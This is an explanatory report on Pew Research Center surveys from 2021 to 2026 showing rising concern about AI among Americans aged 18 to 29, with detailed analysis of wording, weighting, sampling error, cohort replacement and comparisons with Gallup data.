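# Young Americans' growing concern about AI in Pew surveys, 2021–2026

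## What did Pew ask, and whom?

In August 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation in Washington, reported that 55% of Americans aged 18 to 29 are more concerned than excited about the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life. According to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026), this was the first time a majority of that age group had said so. The figure was 31% in 2021, when Pew first asked.

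Pew has asked US adults the question six times. Concern also rose among people aged 30 and older, though mainly in the first two years. How far we can rely on these figures depends on how the question was worded and who answered it.

### The question and its three answers

Pew Research Center's *Wave 195* (2026) gives the current wording. People say what, overall, "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel", and they choose one of three answers:

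- "More excited than concerned" (the percentage who choose this is the excited share)
- "More concerned than excited" (the concerned share)
- "Equally concerned and excited" (the balanced answer)

Pew varies whether the excited or the concerned answer comes first, because some people tend to pick the first answer they see, and it always puts the balanced answer last. People who take part online see no "not sure" option, so those with no opinion must either pick an answer or skip the question. Pew Research Center's *Wave 195* (2026) lists the results of all six surveys, and no more than 2% of adults left the question unanswered in any of them.

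The answers show whether people are more concerned than excited about AI, more excited than concerned, or equally both, but not how strong either feeling is. The concerned share includes people who are slightly uneasy and not excited, as well as people who are badly frightened but somewhat excited. People with great hopes and equally great fears give the balanced answer, as may people who have hardly thought about AI. The concerned share can rise because people become more worried, or because they stay just as worried but become less excited.

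Pew asked for more detail in two surveys. In November 2021, it asked people who leaned toward concern or excitement to give their main reason in their own words (Pew Research Center, *Topline*, 2022). In August 2024, it asked how concerned people were about seven possible problems, including job loss and the misuse of personal information, on a scale from "extremely concerned" to "not at all concerned" (Pew Research Center, *Questionnaire*, 2025). McClain and Park report neither kind of question for 2026, only a separate one on whether AI will lead to more or fewer jobs. Any explanation of why young adults answered as they did in 2026 is therefore an inference.

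### The American Trends Panel

Respondents belong to the American Trends Panel, a group of roughly 10,000 adults who have agreed to take Pew's surveys regularly. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel* explains that nobody can volunteer for the panel; Pew writes to a random sample of households from the US Postal Service's list of residential addresses. In each household, the adult with the next birthday takes a first survey and is then invited to join. The birthday rule keeps the choice within the household random, since otherwise the person keenest on surveys might reply. Pew has recruited by post since 2018; before that, it dialled random telephone numbers.

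The membership changes each year as Pew recruits a new national sample, which brings in people who have recently turned 18, and some existing members drop out. The 18-to-29 group also changes as people age. Anyone who was 26 or older in November 2021 had turned 30 by June 2026, and anyone aged 18 to 21 in June 2026 had been too young to take part in the first survey. The rise from 31% to 55% is therefore a difference between two sets of people who only partly overlap.

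Few of the people Pew approaches join its panel, but members answer at high rates once they have joined. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), about 12% of the people Pew approached responded to the recruitment surveys, and 74% of the respondents invited to join agreed. Of those who agreed, 40% were still active when the June 2026 survey began, and 86% of the active members in the sample completed it. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%.

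Pew weights the answers because people who respond to surveys differ from people who do not, and at a rate that low the difference could badly skew unweighted results. Each member starts with a weight that reflects their chance of having entered the panel. Pew then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the adult population on a list of traits. For example, if women under 30 made up 8% of respondents but 10% of adults, each of their answers would count as 1.25 answers. The list for 2026 includes age, gender, education, race and ethnicity, which Pew matches to the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. It also includes religious affiliation, party, frequency of internet use, and turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election. Finally, Pew trims the most extreme weights so that no single respondent counts for too much.

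Weighting can only correct for the listed traits, which do not include attitudes to AI. The method assumes that 25-year-old graduates who join the panel feel much the same about AI as similar 25-year-olds who threw the invitation letter away. Nothing in Pew's documents suggests that this assumption is false, but weighting does not test it.

Another weakness of a panel is panel conditioning, in which people who answer many surveys may come to know or care more about the topics and so stop resembling the public they represent. Gramlich (2024) reports in *Q&A* that Pew looked for this in 2021 and found no evidence of inaccurate estimates for news consumption, political discussion, partisanship or voting, though joining the panel slightly increased voter registration. Gramlich does not list attitudes to technology among the subjects examined.

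### What the margin of sampling error means

Pew's June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of sampling error of plus or minus 1.8 percentage points for results based on all adults. The margin is how far chance alone is likely to move a result. Pew states it at the 95% level, which means that if it drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would give a figure within 1.8 points of what a survey of every adult in the country would find.

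Smaller groups have wider margins of error. Pew Research Center (2026), a report on AI chatbots and health that uses the same June 2026 survey, gives the sample size and margin for each age group. The margin is 4.7 points for the 569 respondents aged 18 to 29, 3.1 for the 1,256 aged 30 to 49, 3.5 for the 902 aged 50 to 64, and 3.9 for the 756 aged 65 and over. The range around the 55% for young adults is therefore about 50% to 60%, so the survey only narrowly supports the claim that a majority of them are more concerned than excited.

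For a simple random sample of *n* people and a percentage near 50, the margin of error is about 98 divided by the square root of *n*. For 569 people, that is 4.1 points. Pew's figure of 4.7 is larger because it accounts for weighting. When some answers count more than others, the result depends more on fewer people and varies more from sample to sample.

Weighting reduced precision more in the early surveys than in the later ones. In 2021, 10,260 people answered. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 1.0 percentage point, but Pew reports 1.6. It reports the same margin for 2024, when little more than half as many people took part. The later samples are smaller, but their estimates for adults as a whole are not much less precise.

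A comparison between two surveys includes the chance error of both. If two separate samples have margins of error *a* and *b*, the margin for the difference between them is the square root of *a*² + *b*². For example, if each margin is 4.7 points, the margin for the change is about 6.6 points. These margins cover only the chance in who ends up in the sample. Pew cautions that question wording and the practical difficulties of running a survey can also introduce errors.

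### Six surveys, before and after ChatGPT

For the first three surveys, Pew invited every active member of the panel. There were 11,492 active members in November 2021 (Rainie, Funk and colleagues, *Methodology*, 2022), 12,448 in December 2022 (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, *Methodology*, 2023) and 12,932 by the summer of 2023 (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2023).

Pew invited only part of the panel to the later surveys, which saves money and spares members from answering every time. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports that Pew invited 5,961 people in August 2024, and Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025) gives a figure of 5,737 for June 2025. Pew invited 4,069 people in June 2026. Each time, between 86% and 91% of those invited responded.

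| Field dates | People who answered | Margin for all adults | How they answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1–7, 2021 | 10,260 | ±1.6 points | Online |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 11,004 | ±1.4 points | Online |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 11,201 | ±1.4 points | Online |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 5,410 | ±1.6 points | 5,195 online, 215 by telephone |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 5,023 | ±1.6 points | Mostly online, some by telephone |
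| June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 | ±1.8 points | 3,362 online, 126 by telephone |

Pew changed its method in two ways during this series, one of which was the wording. In 2021, the question about excitement and concern began with a definition, "Artificial intelligence computer programs are designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", gave recognizing speech or pictures as an example, and then asked about the increased use of such "computer programs" in daily life. In December 2022, Pew dropped the words "computer programs" and moved the definition to the previous question, which asked how much people had heard or read about AI. It kept that arrangement in 2023 and 2024, and the results in Pew Research Center (2025) still open with the definition. The questionnaire Pew released for 2026 starts with the question about excitement and concern, without a definition before it.

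Until June 2024, the panel worked entirely online, and Pew lent tablets with data plans to members without home internet. Gramlich explains that this captured offline Americans less well than Pew had hoped, so Pew began offering telephone interviews. Only about 4% of respondents used them in both August 2024 and June 2026. Also in 2024, SSRS took over the fieldwork from Ipsos, and Pew recruited extra young adults to the panel.

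Pew also refined its weighting. The variables it listed for 2023 combined age only with gender and education. By 2026 it was also matching race and party within age groups, which matters directly for how well the under-30 sample represents people under 30. Any of these changes could in principle affect comparisons across the years.

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that brought generative AI to a mass public. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request, using patterns learned from very large amounts of existing material. The 2021 survey came a year before the release, and the second survey began only twelve days after it. The survey of July and August 2023 was the first to reach people who had had months to try the chatbot or read about it. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that the share of adults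 who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in the second survey to 33% in the 2023 survey.

The question's wording stayed nearly the same throughout, but people probably had different things in mind when they answered it in later years. In December 2022, Pew tested the public's awareness of AI in daily life by asking about email, online shopping, customer service and music recommendations, among other things, according to Kennedy and colleagues. By August 2024 it was asking about ChatGPT and its competitors by name, and in June 2026 more than half of the respondents (1,919 of 3,488) used AI chatbots.

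## How did the answers change in each age group?

In all four age groups that Pew reports, concern about AI is higher than in 2021 and excitement is lower. But the changes differed so much between groups that some had switched places in the order by 2026. The table gives the percentages from McClain and Park, with the concerned share before the slash and the excited share after it.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
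| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 31 / 25 | 34 / 21 | 41 / 13 | 43 / 11 | 37 / 18 |
| December 2022 | 29 / 19 | 34 / 18 | 43 / 14 | 45 / 10 | 38 / 15 |
| July–August 2023 | 42 / 17 | 48 / 13 | 59 / 7 | 61 / 4 | 52 / 10 |
| August 2024 | 39 / 19 | 47 / 14 | 56 / 7 | 59 / 4 | 51 / 11 |
| June 2025 | 47 / 14 | 48 / 15 | 52 / 7 | 56 / 4 | 50 / 10 |
| June 2026 | 55 / 11 | 51 / 12 | 47 / 8 | 59 / 4 | 52 / 9 |

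In the first five surveys, concern increased with each older age group. In June 2026, people aged 65 and over were still the most concerned, but among the three younger groups concern decreased with age, from 18-to-29-year-olds to 50-to-64-year-olds. The concerned share among 18-to-29-year-olds was 17 points lower than among 50-to-64-year-olds in August 2024 and 8 points higher in June 2026.

### An uneven rise among young adults

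The share of young adults who were concerned was 31% in 2021, 29% in December 2022, 42% in the summer of 2023, 39% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. The changes from one survey to the next were −2, +13, −3, +8 and +8 points. The largest rise came in 2023 and took less than eight months. Leaving out the 2022 and 2023 surveys makes the increase look like a steady 8 points per survey, although the first of those 8-point rises took almost three years.

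News coverage tends to shorten the series further. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults*, a news story on Pew's findings, gives only the total increase of 24 points since 2021. The years in between matter when looking for a cause. Young adults' concern was already 11 points above its 2021 level by August 2023, which nothing that began in 2025 can explain, though it might explain the 16 points added after August 2024.

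The concerned share rose in every age group between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. It rose by 13 points among young adults, by 14 among people aged 30 to 49, and by 16 in each of the two older groups. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life*, it also rose from 31% to 47% among adults who had heard a lot about AI, and by 19 points to 58% among those who had heard a little.

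### Different directions after 2023

Since 2023, concern has risen by another 13 points among young adults and by 3 points among people aged 30 to 49. It has fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64 and by 2 points among those aged 65 and over, though the 2-point drop is well within sampling error.

Among the over-30s as a whole, concern rose mainly in the first two years. Weighted by size, the three older groups had a combined concerned share of about 39% in 2021, 55% in 2023 and 52% in 2026. The small decline after 2023 is an average of a slight rise in one group, a large fall in another and near stability in the third. Only the oldest group roughly followed the combined pattern of a steep rise and then little change, and even its concerned share dipped to 56% in 2025 before returning to 59%.

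In the 50-to-64 group, the concerned share fell in three surveys in a row, from 59% to 56%, 52% and then 47%. That left it only 6 points above its 2021 level, while the other three groups are 16 to 24 points above theirs.

Concern in the two oldest groups peaked in 2023, so any later figure would look like a decline from that year. Splitting the series at August 2024 instead gives much the same picture. From then until June 2026, concern rose 16 points among young adults and 4 points among people aged 30 to 49, fell 9 points among those aged 50 to 64, and did not change in the oldest group.

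### Why the national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026

After 2023, two large shifts in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so the national share of people who were concerned barely changed, at 52%, 51%, 50% and 52%.

The national concerned share is an average of the four age groups' shares, weighted by each group's size. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Annual Estimates of the Resident Population by Single Year of Age* (2025) gives those sizes. In July 2024 the country had about 267 million adults, of whom 20% were aged 18 to 29, 34% were 30 to 49, 23% were 50 to 64, and 23% were 65 or over. Multiplying each group's population by the change in its concerned share since 2023 shows roughly how many more or fewer concerned people it now has.

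| Age group | Change in concerned share, 2021–2023 | Change in concerned share, 2023–2026 | Population, July 2024 | Change in number of concerned people, 2023–2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | +11 points | +13 points | 53.8 million | +7.0 million |
| 30–49 | +14 points | +3 points | 89.8 million | +2.7 million |
| 50–64 | +18 points | −12 points | 62.1 million | −7.5 million |
| 65 and over | +18 points | −2 points | 61.2 million | −1.2 million |

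The last column adds up to 1 million more concerned people out of 267 million adults, or about 0.4 percentage points. Young adults alone would have raised the national figure by 2.6 points, and the 50-to-64 group alone would have lowered it by 2.8. The other two groups together added about half a point.

The result is approximate. Weighting the group figures by these population shares gives a national concerned share of 52.3% in 2023 and 52.7% in 2026, while Pew reports 52% for both years. Pew rounds its published group figures to whole numbers, which is enough to explain the gap. The population figures Pew uses for weighting also differ slightly from these because they cover only people who live outside institutions, as Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) note in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. For all six surveys, the calculation comes within one point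 of Pew's national figure.

The calculation also assumes that the age groups stayed the same size, but the population aged 65 and over grew by 3.1% between 2023 and 2024 alone, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Older Adults Outnumber Children in 11 States* (2025). Because that group is more concerned than average, its growth raises the national figure, but at that pace only by about a tenth of a point in three years.

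From 2021 to 2023, by contrast, concern rose in every age group. The national figure went up by 15 points. By the same calculation, young adults accounted for only about 2 of those points, because they are a fifth of the adult population and had the smallest rise.

### Where the answers of people aged 50 to 64 went

Among people in their fifties and early sixties, the concerned share fell by 12 points. Nearly all of that shift was to the balanced answer, and the excited share rose only from 7% to 8%.

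McClain and Park's table omits the share of each age group that gave the balanced answer, but we can estimate it by subtracting the concerned and excited shares from 100. This estimate also includes the few people who gave no answer. We can check the method for June 2025, because *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports balanced shares of 39%, 37%, 40% and 39%, from the youngest group to the oldest. Subtraction gives 39%, 37%, 41% and 40%, which is at most one point too high.

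| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 44 | 45 | 46 | 46 |
| December 2022 | 52 | 48 | 43 | 45 |
| July–August 2023 | 41 | 39 | 34 | 35 |
| August 2024 | 42 | 39 | 37 | 37 |
| June 2025 | 39 | 37 | 41 | 40 |
| June 2026 | 34 | 37 | 45 | 37 |

*Balanced answer plus no answer, in percent, calculated by subtraction.*

Among people aged 50 to 64, the share with mixed feelings fell from 46% in 2021 to 34% in 2023, then rose to 45% by 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned has not recovered; it was 13% in 2021 and 8% in 2026.

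It is less clear what this means for their level of worry. Someone who switches from "more concerned than excited" to "equally concerned and excited" may have become less worried about AI, or may be just as worried but more excited.

Among young adults, by contrast, the share in neither the concerned nor the excited camp fell from 41% in 2023, the highest of any age group, to 34% in 2026, the lowest.

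### Did young adults' optimism fade?

In November 2021, 31% of young adults were already more concerned than excited about AI, 25% were more excited than concerned, and about 44%, the largest share, were equally concerned and excited. They were the least concerned and most excited of the four age groups. The Axios headline describes the change among them as fading optimism. This is partly right, because their excited share fell from 25% to 11%, but as a group they were not optimistic to begin with.

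Adults under 30 also had mixed opinions about particular technologies. Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that in the 2021 survey they were more likely than adults aged 65 and over to think widespread use of self-driving cars was a good idea for society, but also more likely to think widespread use of facial recognition by police was a bad one. Someone who holds both views could reasonably say they are equally concerned and excited about AI in general.

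Falling excitement alone also doesn't explain when concern rose. Between 2021 and December 2022, excitement among young adults fell by 6 points, but concern fell too, by 2 points, and the share giving the balanced answer grew to about half. In 2023, concern rose by 13 points while excitement fell by only 2, so almost all of the rise corresponds to a drop in the balanced answer. A large rise in concern coincided with a large fall in excitement only after August 2024, when concern rose by 16 points and excitement and the balanced answer each fell by about 8. Even then, few people may have moved directly from excitement to concern, because the totals would look the same if some excited people had moved to the balanced answer while an equal number moved from there to concern.

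The excited share also fell in the older age groups between 2021 and 2026, from 21% to 12% among people aged 30 to 49, from 13% to 8% among those aged 50 to 64, and from 11% to 4% among those aged 65 and over. Young adults had the largest fall in percentage points, but the oldest group's fall was proportionally larger. In 2021 the excited share among young adults was 4 points higher than among people aged 30 to 49. Since 2025 it has been a point lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

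## Could the rise be a product of the survey itself?

Survey figures can change even if nobody has changed their mind. Chance might have put more worried people into the later samples, or Pew might have changed how it asked the question. The people under 30 in 2026 are also not all the same people who were under 30 in 2021, and the group might be more worried for that reason. Pew's published figures allow a rough test of each possibility.

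### How much could be chance?

The margin of error for the difference between two survey percentages is the square root of *a*² + *b*², where *a* and *b* are the margins for each percentage. That is less than *a* + *b*, because the two errors are rarely both large and in opposite directions. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a difference larger than this margin about one time in 20.

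Pew's margin of error for young adults was 4.1 percentage points in 2024, 4.2 in 2025 (Pew Research Center, 2025) and 4.7 in 2026. For people aged 50 to 64, it was 3.1, 3.1 and 3.5 points in those years.

Pew's methodology for 2023 gives no margins of error by age, but 5.3 points is a cautious estimate for both young adults and people aged 50 to 64. That is the margin for the smallest group Pew lists, the 789 people who had heard nothing about AI (Pew Research Center). Both age groups probably had more than 789 members in 2023, because that survey was twice as large as the 2024 one, which included 763 young adults and 1,342 people aged 50 to 64.

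| Age group | Surveys compared | Concerned share | Change | Margin for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 2023 and 2024 | 42% to 39% | −3 | ±6.7 |
| 18–29 | 2024 and 2025 | 39% to 47% | +8 | ±5.9 |
| 18–29 | 2025 and 2026 | 47% to 55% | +8 | ±6.3 |
| 18–29 | 2023 and 2026 | 42% to 55% | +13 | ±7.1 |
| 50–64 | 2023 and 2026 | 59% to 47% | −12 | ±6.4 |

The dip among young adults in 2024 could easily be chance, and the true share who were concerned may have been about 40% in both years. The other four changes are larger than their margins of error, even allowing for rounding. A published change of 8 points could be as small as 7, which is still more than the 6.3-point margin.

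The two 8-point rises came one after the other in the same age group and add up to 16 points between 2024 and 2026. The margin of error for that change is 6.2 points, and chance would produce a change that large less than once in 100,000 tries. Each rise is weaker evidence on its own because it exceeds its margin by only about 2 points. With four age groups and five intervals between surveys, there are 20 comparisons, and chance alone would push about one of them past its margin.

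The formula also assumes that Pew drew a new sample each time, but many panel members answered more than once. Based on Pew Research Center's counts of active members from each recruitment round, about 83% of the panel in the summer of 2023 had joined by November 2021. If people tend to give the same answer twice, an unusually worried sample in one year will be followed by another, and part of the error cancels out when we subtract one year's result from the other's. The true margins are therefore probably somewhat narrower than those in the table.

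The contrast between the age groups is also too large to be chance. From 2024 to 2026, the concerned share rose by 16 points among young adults and fell by 9 among people aged 50 to 64. Those changes differ by 25 points, with a margin of error of about 8. The 4-point rise among people aged 30 to 49 is about the same size as its margin of error, so it may be chance.

Sampling error leaves the order of the age groups in 2026 partly uncertain. Young adults were 8 points more concerned than people aged 50 to 64, which exceeds the margin of error of 5.9 points. They were 4 points more concerned than people aged 30 to 49 and 4 points less concerned than those aged 65 and over, but both gaps are within their margins of error, so McClain and Park describe young adults' concern as "on par" with that of both groups.

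### Did changes in method produce the rise?

The largest change in wording came between the first two surveys, when Pew simplified the question and moved the definition of AI into the one before it. Pew also changed what it asked immediately beforehand. In 2021, it asked half of respondents whether technology had had a mostly positive or mostly negative effect on society, and asked the other half the same about science (Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 99* (2022)). From 2022 to 2024, it asked how much people had heard about AI.

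Despite these changes, the concerned share barely moved between the two surveys, going from 37% to 38% nationally and from 31% to 29% among young adults. No age group shifted by more than 2 points. The wording could have had a large effect only if opinion itself had moved by a similar amount in the opposite direction.

The big jump came next, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, and a change in wording cannot explain it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025) shows that Pew used the same definition and the same two questions in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

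The definition may matter more for the latest rise, because it is missing from the 2026 questionnaire, Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The definition's example of AI was recognizing speech or pictures, which is fairly unthreatening, so removing it might make people more concerned. But the definition also described AI as learning "tasks that humans typically do", which might bring job losses to mind, so removing it might make people less concerned. To produce the pattern Pew found, the removal would have to raise concern among young adults and lower it among people in their fifties. By 2024, only 6% of adults had heard nothing at all about AI, so few would have needed the definition to understand the question.

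Telephone interviews are an even weaker explanation. Pew introduced them between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, so the rise from 39% to 55% took place entirely after the change. People sometimes answer a live interviewer differently from a web page, but telephone respondents make up only about 4% of the sample. If they carry a similar share of the total weight, an interviewer effect that changed the concerned share among them by 25 points would move the overall result by only 1 point.

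Pew did change how it weights its samples during part of the rise. Between August 2024 and June 2025, as the concerned share of young adults went from 39% to 47%, it began matching the party and racial mix within each age group to the population and weighting by how people had voted in 2024. These changes could have contributed to the rise if the earlier samples of young adults had too many people from a group that worries less about AI.

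But the groups affected hardly differ in their answers. In June 2025, according to Pew Research Center, the concerned share was 50% among Republicans and Republican leaners and 51% among Democrats and Democratic leaners. It ranged from 47% to 52% across the racial and ethnic groups that Pew reports. Even if the parties were 20 points apart among young adults, a correction that shifted the party mix by 10 points would move the result by only 2 points. Pew weighted by the same list of traits in 2025 and 2026, so the new method cannot explain any of the second 8-point rise.

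### Is 2021 a fair starting point?

Paul Roetzer is the founder and chief executive of SmarterX, which publishes research and a podcast about AI in business. In SmarterX's *Young Americans Just Turned Against AI Over Job Fears*, he objects that ChatGPT did not exist in 2021 and that the average person asked about AI in daily life then would have had no idea what the question meant. He accepts that concern has risen and says he expected an increase of more than 24 points.

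Roetzer is right that many people knew little about AI. Even in December 2022, 15% of adults had heard or read nothing about it and another 59% only "a little". But he overstates how confused they would have been in 2021. The question included a definition, and about four in five of those who were more concerned than excited gave a main reason when Pew asked for one (Pew Research Center). The most common reason was losing jobs to AI, followed by surveillance, hacking and digital privacy.

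The better version of his objection is that people understood the question but had a different technology in mind. A 25-year-old who felt relaxed about AI in 2021 may have been thinking of voice assistants and music recommendations. If she is worried about chatbots in 2026, her opinion of voice assistants may not have changed. The comparison is still a fair measure of a real change in how the public feels about AI as it exists at the time, but it is less useful for judging whether people have turned against something they once liked.

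The simplest way to deal with the problem is to measure the change from a later starting point. The table shows the change in the concerned share, in percentage points, from each of four starting points to June 2026.

| Starting survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | +24 | +17 | +6 | +16 | +15 |
| December 2022 | +26 | +17 | +4 | +14 | +14 |
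| July–August 2023 | +13 | +3 | −12 | −2 | 0 |
| August 2024 | +16 | +4 | −9 | 0 | +1 |

The rise among young adults is slightly larger when measured from December 2022, but ChatGPT was then less than three weeks old and few people can have formed a settled view of it. The summer of 2023 is a safer baseline, and the rise since then is 13 points, a little over half of the original 24.

The choice of baseline matters far more for everyone else. Among adults as a whole, concern has risen 15 points since 2021 but has not risen since 2023. Roetzer's objection therefore weakens the claim that Americans in general keep growing more concerned more than it weakens the claim about young adults.

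### Could new people entering the age group explain it?

If each new set of 18-year-olds were more concerned than the people turning 30, the share of 18-to-29-year-olds who are concerned would rise even if nobody changed their mind. Researchers call this cohort replacement.

About 4.6 years passed between the first survey and the latest one, and the age group spans 12 years. So 4.6/12, or about 38%, of the people in the group in June 2026 had been under 18 in November 2021. The other 62% were already in it. Suppose that this 62% had kept the original concerned share of 31%. To bring the whole group to 55%, the share *x* among the newer members would have to satisfy

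0.62 × 31 + 0.38 × *x* = 55

which gives *x* ≈ 94%. Nearly every American aged 18 to about 22 would have to be more concerned than excited, while people only a few years older remained at 31%. No age group has come anywhere near 94% in any of Pew's six surveys.

If 70% of the newer members were concerned, which is a more believable figure, the share among people who were already in the group would still have had to rise from 31% to about 46%.

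Replacement alone cannot explain the rise over the shorter period from August 2024 to June 2026, because only about 15.5% of the group was new. If concern among the remaining members had stayed at 39%, the figure for the whole group would have reached only 48% or 49% even if every newcomer were concerned, still below the share Pew found.

These calculations rest on a few assumptions:

- The population is spread evenly across the ages from 18 to 29.
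- People who turned 30 and left the group had been as concerned as those who stayed.
- Migration, and people joining or leaving Pew's panel, did not change the mix of opinion.
- Pew's percentages are exact.

The second assumption matters most. If the people who left had been less worried than the rest, their departure alone would raise the average. If only 20% of those who left after 2021 had been concerned, about 83% of the newcomers would need to be concerned, instead of 94%. But a figure as low as 20% is unlikely, because 34% of people aged 30 to 49, the next age group up, were concerned in 2021.

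For 2024 to 2026 we don't need the second assumption. Replacing 15.5% of a group can raise the share who are concerned by at most 15.5 points, and only if everyone who left was unconcerned and everyone who arrived was concerned. The observed rise was 16 points. The true rise may have been somewhat smaller because of sampling error, but no realistic mix of arrivals and departures would come close to producing it. Many young adults must therefore have changed their answer.

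The same method works for the fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64. About 19% of the people in that group in June 2026 had turned 50 since the summer of 2023. They came from the 30-to-49 group, where 48% were more concerned than excited in 2023, compared with 59% of people aged 50 to 64. If nobody in either group had changed their mind, the concerned share would now be 0.81 × 59 + 0.19 × 48, or about 57%. Replacement therefore explains about 2 of the 12 points. Most of the fall must come from people who were more concerned than excited in 2023 and no longer say so.

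### Age, period and cohort effects

Researchers who study changes in opinion usually distinguish between age, period and cohort effects. An age effect is a change in people's views as they move through life. A period effect is a change among people of all ages caused by events such as a war or a new technology. A cohort effect is a lasting difference between people born at different times, often because of what they lived through when young.

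No simple age, cohort or period effect fits the whole series on its own. A stable age effect would leave the figure for 18-to-29-year-olds unchanged, since every survey covers the same ages. A cohort effect is too slow because it depends on new people gradually replacing older ones in the age group. A period effect fits the 2023 jump well, because concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group within eight months. But an effect that is the same for everyone cannot explain why concern then rose among young adults and fell among people in their fifties.

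The most likely remaining possibility is that something since 2023 has affected people differently depending on their age or when they were born. We cannot tell which from Pew's surveys. A 24-year-old in 2026 might have become worried because she was starting out in life, in which case the worry could fade as she gets older. Or she might belong to a generation that will stay wary of AI.

The difficulty is partly mathematical. Ignoring birthdays, a person's age *A* is the survey year *P* minus the birth year *C*, so *A* − *P* + *C* is always zero. Suppose concern depends on the sum α*A* + β*P* + γ*C*. Adding any number *k* to α and γ and subtracting it from β leaves the predictions unchanged. The data alone therefore cannot show how much of a steady trend is due to age, period or cohort. Researchers have to add an outside assumption, for instance that views on a topic do not change with age.

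### What following the same people could show

Pew's published figures show only net change. An 8-point rise could mean that 8% of young adults became concerned and none stopped being concerned, or that 20% became concerned and 12% stopped. The first would suggest that opinion is steadily hardening, and the second that many people don't hold their views firmly.

Because the same panel members answer repeatedly, Pew could match each person's answers and see which of these happened. It could also check whether the people who became concerned had first started using chatbots or lost a job. The order of events would not prove a cause, but it could rule some causes out. Pew has linked surveys this way before. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2024) gives margins of error for people who answered both Wave 146 and Wave 151.

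The best data for such a study cover the 2023 jump. Starting in 2024, Pew invited only part of the panel, so fewer people will have answered both before and after the more recent rise among young adults.

People also drop out of the panel. Of the 8,778 who joined through the 2018 recruitment, 4,097 were still active in the summer of 2023, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Pew also could not trace the earlier views of its youngest respondents, who were still children when it first asked the question.

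## Do other surveys find the same change?

Gallup, a polling company with its own panel of randomly recruited adults, has asked Americans about AI every year since 2023 in a survey it runs with Bentley University. Respondents say whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Among 18-to-29-year-olds, the answers have changed in almost the same way as Pew's. The first row of the table comes from Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and the second from McClain and Park.

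| Share of 18-to-29-year-olds | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI does more harm than good | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| More concerned than excited | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |

Both figures fell by 3 points in 2024 and then rose twice, by 9 and 11 points at Gallup and by 8 points both times at Pew. Gallup recruits its own respondents and words its question differently, so a quirk of Pew's questionnaire or weighting is unlikely to explain the rise. But the two panels share a weakness because both consist of people willing to answer surveys repeatedly.

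The levels in the two surveys are less comparable than the changes. Gallup asks people to judge what AI does to society, while Pew asks how AI's spread into daily life makes them feel. More people also choose the middle answer in Gallup's survey. In 2026, 52% of all adults told Gallup that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, while 37% chose Pew's middle answer.

### Less excitement and more anger, but no more anxiety

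Gallup also surveys Gen Z for the Walton Family Foundation, a charity, and GSV Ventures, an investment firm. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports on an online survey of 1,572 people aged 14 to 29, conducted from February 24 to March 4, 2026, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. Of these people, 877 were adult members of Gallup's panel. Gallup reached the other 695, aged 14 to 18, through panel members with children at home, so this sample is much younger than Pew's.

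Respondents read that artificial intelligence makes them feel a certain way, and said how far they agreed. The survey defined AI as the generative kind, which creates new content on request. Between 2025 and 2026:

- excitement fell from 36% to 22%
- hopefulness fell from 27% to 18%
- anger rose from 22% to 31%
- anxiety held steady at about 42%

If the 2025 sample had a similar margin of error, each change has a margin of about 5 points, so the first three are too large to be chance. Curiosity was the most common feeling in 2026, at 49%, but Gallup could not compare it with the year before.

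Because people could agree with as many of these feelings as they liked, Gallup's survey can separate growing worry from fading excitement. Either one raises Pew's concerned share. Gallup's results suggest that lost excitement accounts for a good part of the most recent rise in that share. Worry may also have grown, since anger rose 9 points and "anxious" is a narrower word than "concerned". Someone can be concerned about what AI does to elections without feeling anxious about it.

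The same difference in format explains why 22% of Gen Z feel excited in this survey, while Pew counts only 11% of young adults as excited. Gallup's 22% includes people who feel excited but even more worried, whom Pew counts as concerned.

### Young adults compared with older groups in 2026

Two other surveys from 2026 asked what effect people expect AI to have, and the youngest adults were the most negative in both. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pew's survey of 5,119 adults, conducted from February 17 to 23. Pew asked whether AI's impact on society over the next 20 years would be positive, negative or equally both, and also offered "not sure" as an answer.

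The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania twice asked adults a similar question about AI's impact on the United States over the next 10 years. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the results by age. Like Pew's respondents, these adults belong to a randomly recruited online panel, but it is a different panel, so their answers are a better check on Pew's findings than Pew's own February survey.

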